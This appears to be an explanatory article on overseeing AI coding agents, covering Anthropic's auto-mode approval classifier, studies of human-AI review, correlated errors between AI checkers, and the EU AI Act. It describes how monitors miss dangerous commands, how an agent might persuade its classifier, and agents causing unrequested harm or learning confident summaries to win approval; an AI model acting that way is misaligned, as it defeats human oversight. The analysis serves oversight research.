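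Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that the classifier still misses some dangerous commands. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so there would be less need for anyone to catch a bad command.

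### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the severity scale, deleting rows from a live database scored 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

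Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages don't show how often serious harm happens in each mode, because they leave out sessions that the monitoring didn't flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the monitoring flagged three times as many in auto mode:

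| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions (assumed) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions (assumed) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions, despite the lower percentage. The two modes would be equal if the monitoring flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, or how many there were in total. The monitoring may flag auto mode sessions more often because they tend to run longer. But longer sessions also get more work done, so a fair comparison would measure harm per task.

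Users also chose their own mode, and the most dangerous work may have stayed under manual approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each step when he works on live systems. An agent has more chances to damage a live database in a session like his than in one where it edits a test program. This difference in the work could explain part of the gap even if the classifier had no effect.

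The grading is another weakness. Anthropic doesn't say whether the grading model had access to the mode used in each session, or whether people checked its grades. If the grader and the classifier miss the same kind of harm, the classifier will let it through and the grader won't count it, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and tells customers that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's comparison is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm in real projects. The testers' experiment is stronger evidence that the classifier recognises dangerous commands, because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

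### When AI help makes people agree with the AI

Another option is to leave the decision to people and have an AI help them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, and used the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each question.

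Without help, people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet. But people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%.

Other participants had help from an AI. Some saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

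| | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions: people without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions: people with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions that this AI got wrong: people without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Questions that this AI got wrong: people with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. People would answer 127 of those correctly without help, but only about 71 with Sonnet's suggestions. They would make up most of the loss on questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy would barely change. With Gemini, overall accuracy rose.

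Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. In one set of questions about lying, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another of its three suggestions was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion picked the correct one.

Shi and colleagues also collected answers from people and AI separately and used rules to choose between them, for example by taking the more confident answer. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate alone. A rule based on confidence can't correct the AI when it is confidently wrong, because the rule never selects the person's answer.

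Shi and colleagues tested people with and without help in separate studies rather than assigning them at random, so differences between the participants may explain some of the results. They also chose tasks on which both people and AI make many mistakes, and they paid online raters, who may know less about the work than a firm's own staff. Still, the drop in corrections was large with both kinds of help, and it fits earlier experiments in which people accepted wrong answers to problems they could have solved themselves.

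Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, or asking for their judgement before revealing it. A firm that automates approval could do the same by having a reviewer judge a sample of actions before seeing the classifier's decisions.

### Would a second AI make the same mistakes?

In the same study, Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. The correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and a model, where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance. Replacing a human reviewer with a second AI may therefore make the check less independent, even if the AI is more accurate.

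Suppose the manager's assistant rereads its own budget and accepts 10% of the wrong lines, and a second model accepts 5% of them. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the wrong lines. If the second model accepts only lines that the first also accepts, the figure is 5%, so the first model's review adds nothing to the second's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of errors that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes:

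Share that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

They tested 15 models from five families on statements with known answers. When they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the budget example, correlations of this size would give:

| How the models' mistakes overlap | Correlation | Wrong lines that both accept, per 1,000 |
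|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 0 | 5 |
| Like models of different families | 0.26 | 22 |
| Like models of the same family | 0.36 | 29 |
| As much as possible | 0.69 | 50 |

Buying the second model from another developer would help a little, but far less than if its errors were independent of the first model's. In the tests, even this small advantage depended on how the models' judgements were read. With one method, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, but with another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

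*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily a more independent checker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the problems reported by AI reviewers overlapped by 52% when the same model did both reviews and by 37–46% when different models did. A second model can therefore find new problems, but much of its report will repeat the first.

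People and classifiers can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed than those it blocked, probably because some of the commands looked harmless.

The information a checker receives may matter as much as which model does the checking. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its classifier so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. In tests, the classifier did worse when it received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

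A checker also needs something to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate statement of what a program should do can only check the code against itself. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged an answer once it also had the source passages. Similarly, even a capable model checking the manager's budget would probably miss the cancelled licence without the contracts list.

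With the list, she might not need a second AI. A short program could look up each licence and report any that had expired. It would fail if the list were out of date, but it would not repeat the assistant's misreading of the budget.

### Does approving an agent's work wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the way to fix poor human oversight is to support the people who do it. They think the design of current agents erodes the skills that oversight needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, then asks the user to approve one step at a time. The user gets less practice at the work and so becomes less able to recognise a mistake.

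They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent using approvals as a sign of success, tired people will reward work that is easy to approve. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review harder.

One proposal is to have people do some tasks without AI, so that they keep the skills to judge its work. Others are to limit what agents may do without approval, enforce breaks, and have people record their own view before seeing the agent's. These measures address different causes of poor checking; a break, for example, may help someone who is tired, but not someone who has never learned to prepare a budget.

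One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it works. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people need judgement to use an explanation, and that relying on AI may weaken that judgement.

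Their evidence is stronger for the problem than for the remedies. Studies of automation show that people monitor reliable systems poorly, but much of the evidence on lasting skill loss from language models is early or comes from users' own accounts. They drew their proposals from several fields and haven't tested them together on people who supervise agents. They do recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, such as whether a licence is still on the contracts list.

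Even if software takes over routine approvals, people could still review the agent's plans. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about this. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or letting plans through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

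Felder and colleagues then built a system that displays a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts. The 16 developers who tried it felt more in control than with ordinary planning tools and raised more points about what the software should do and how to test it. They also took longer. These results suggest they reviewed the plans more closely, but are weak evidence that they would have caught more mistakes. Agents can also depart from an approved plan, so someone still has to check the result.

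### Who checks the checker?

Automated approval could become another tool that nobody checks. Users who don't notice the harmful actions it allows will probably count them as successes, as they do with the agent's errors when they miss them.

A checker that nobody watches can still catch more than an inattentive person. In the example with ten dangerous actions, the classifier misses about one and the person misses eight or nine. But those numbers hold only for the version and the commands that Anthropic tested. If a new agent makes a different kind of mistake, the classifier might miss far more, and users would have no reason to notice.

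A classifier's mistakes can also spread more widely than a person's, because it may allow the same bad command for every customer at once, whereas different people overlook different commands. But engineers can test a classifier on thousands of planted commands, which could tire human reviewers or make them suspicious, and then correct the fault for everyone. The random audits described in the previous section would work here too, if the auditor samples actions the classifier allowed as well as those it blocked.

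Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported whether people read an agent's finished work less carefully once software approves its actions. People might assume that the software has checked the work too, or they might read it more carefully because hundreds of approval prompts no longer take up their attention.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A program that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that drafts a department's budget would not.

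According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers who develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

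In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for placing the duty on providers, because employers control many causes of the bias, such as workload. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To establish that a reviewer was biased, a court would need to know the right decision, which is often unclear. Warnings have had mixed results in experiments, which suggests that awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it.

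Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so software could probably handle routine approvals. But the article requires oversight by "natural persons", so a competent person would still have to be able to monitor the system and intervene. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

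None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them just before the deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### How to test a division of labour

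Some firms already divide the checking sensibly between software and people. Vorwerck describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who lets software approve most actions but not messages to other people. To test whether such a division is safer, researchers could randomly assign teams to manual approval, automated approval, or automated approval combined with human review of plans and irreversible actions. They would need to count serious mistakes per completed task in all sessions, including sessions that no monitoring system had flagged. Graders shouldn't know which arrangement a team had used.

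The trial would also have to test people and software on the same errors, because their separate catch rates don't show how many errors get past both.

Researchers should also record what people do with the time they save. The division works as intended if the manager spends an hour on the contracts list instead of clicking through prompts. If she uses the hour to start three more agents, she may check less of each one's work. A test without AI after six months would show whether she could still find the mistakes the software leaves to her.

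Serious mistakes are rare, so such a trial would have to be large. If they occur in one session in 1,000 with manual approval and one in 2,000 with automated approval, researchers would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers have that many, but the companies that sell coding agents do. They could run the trial in their own products and let outside researchers choose and grade the sessions.
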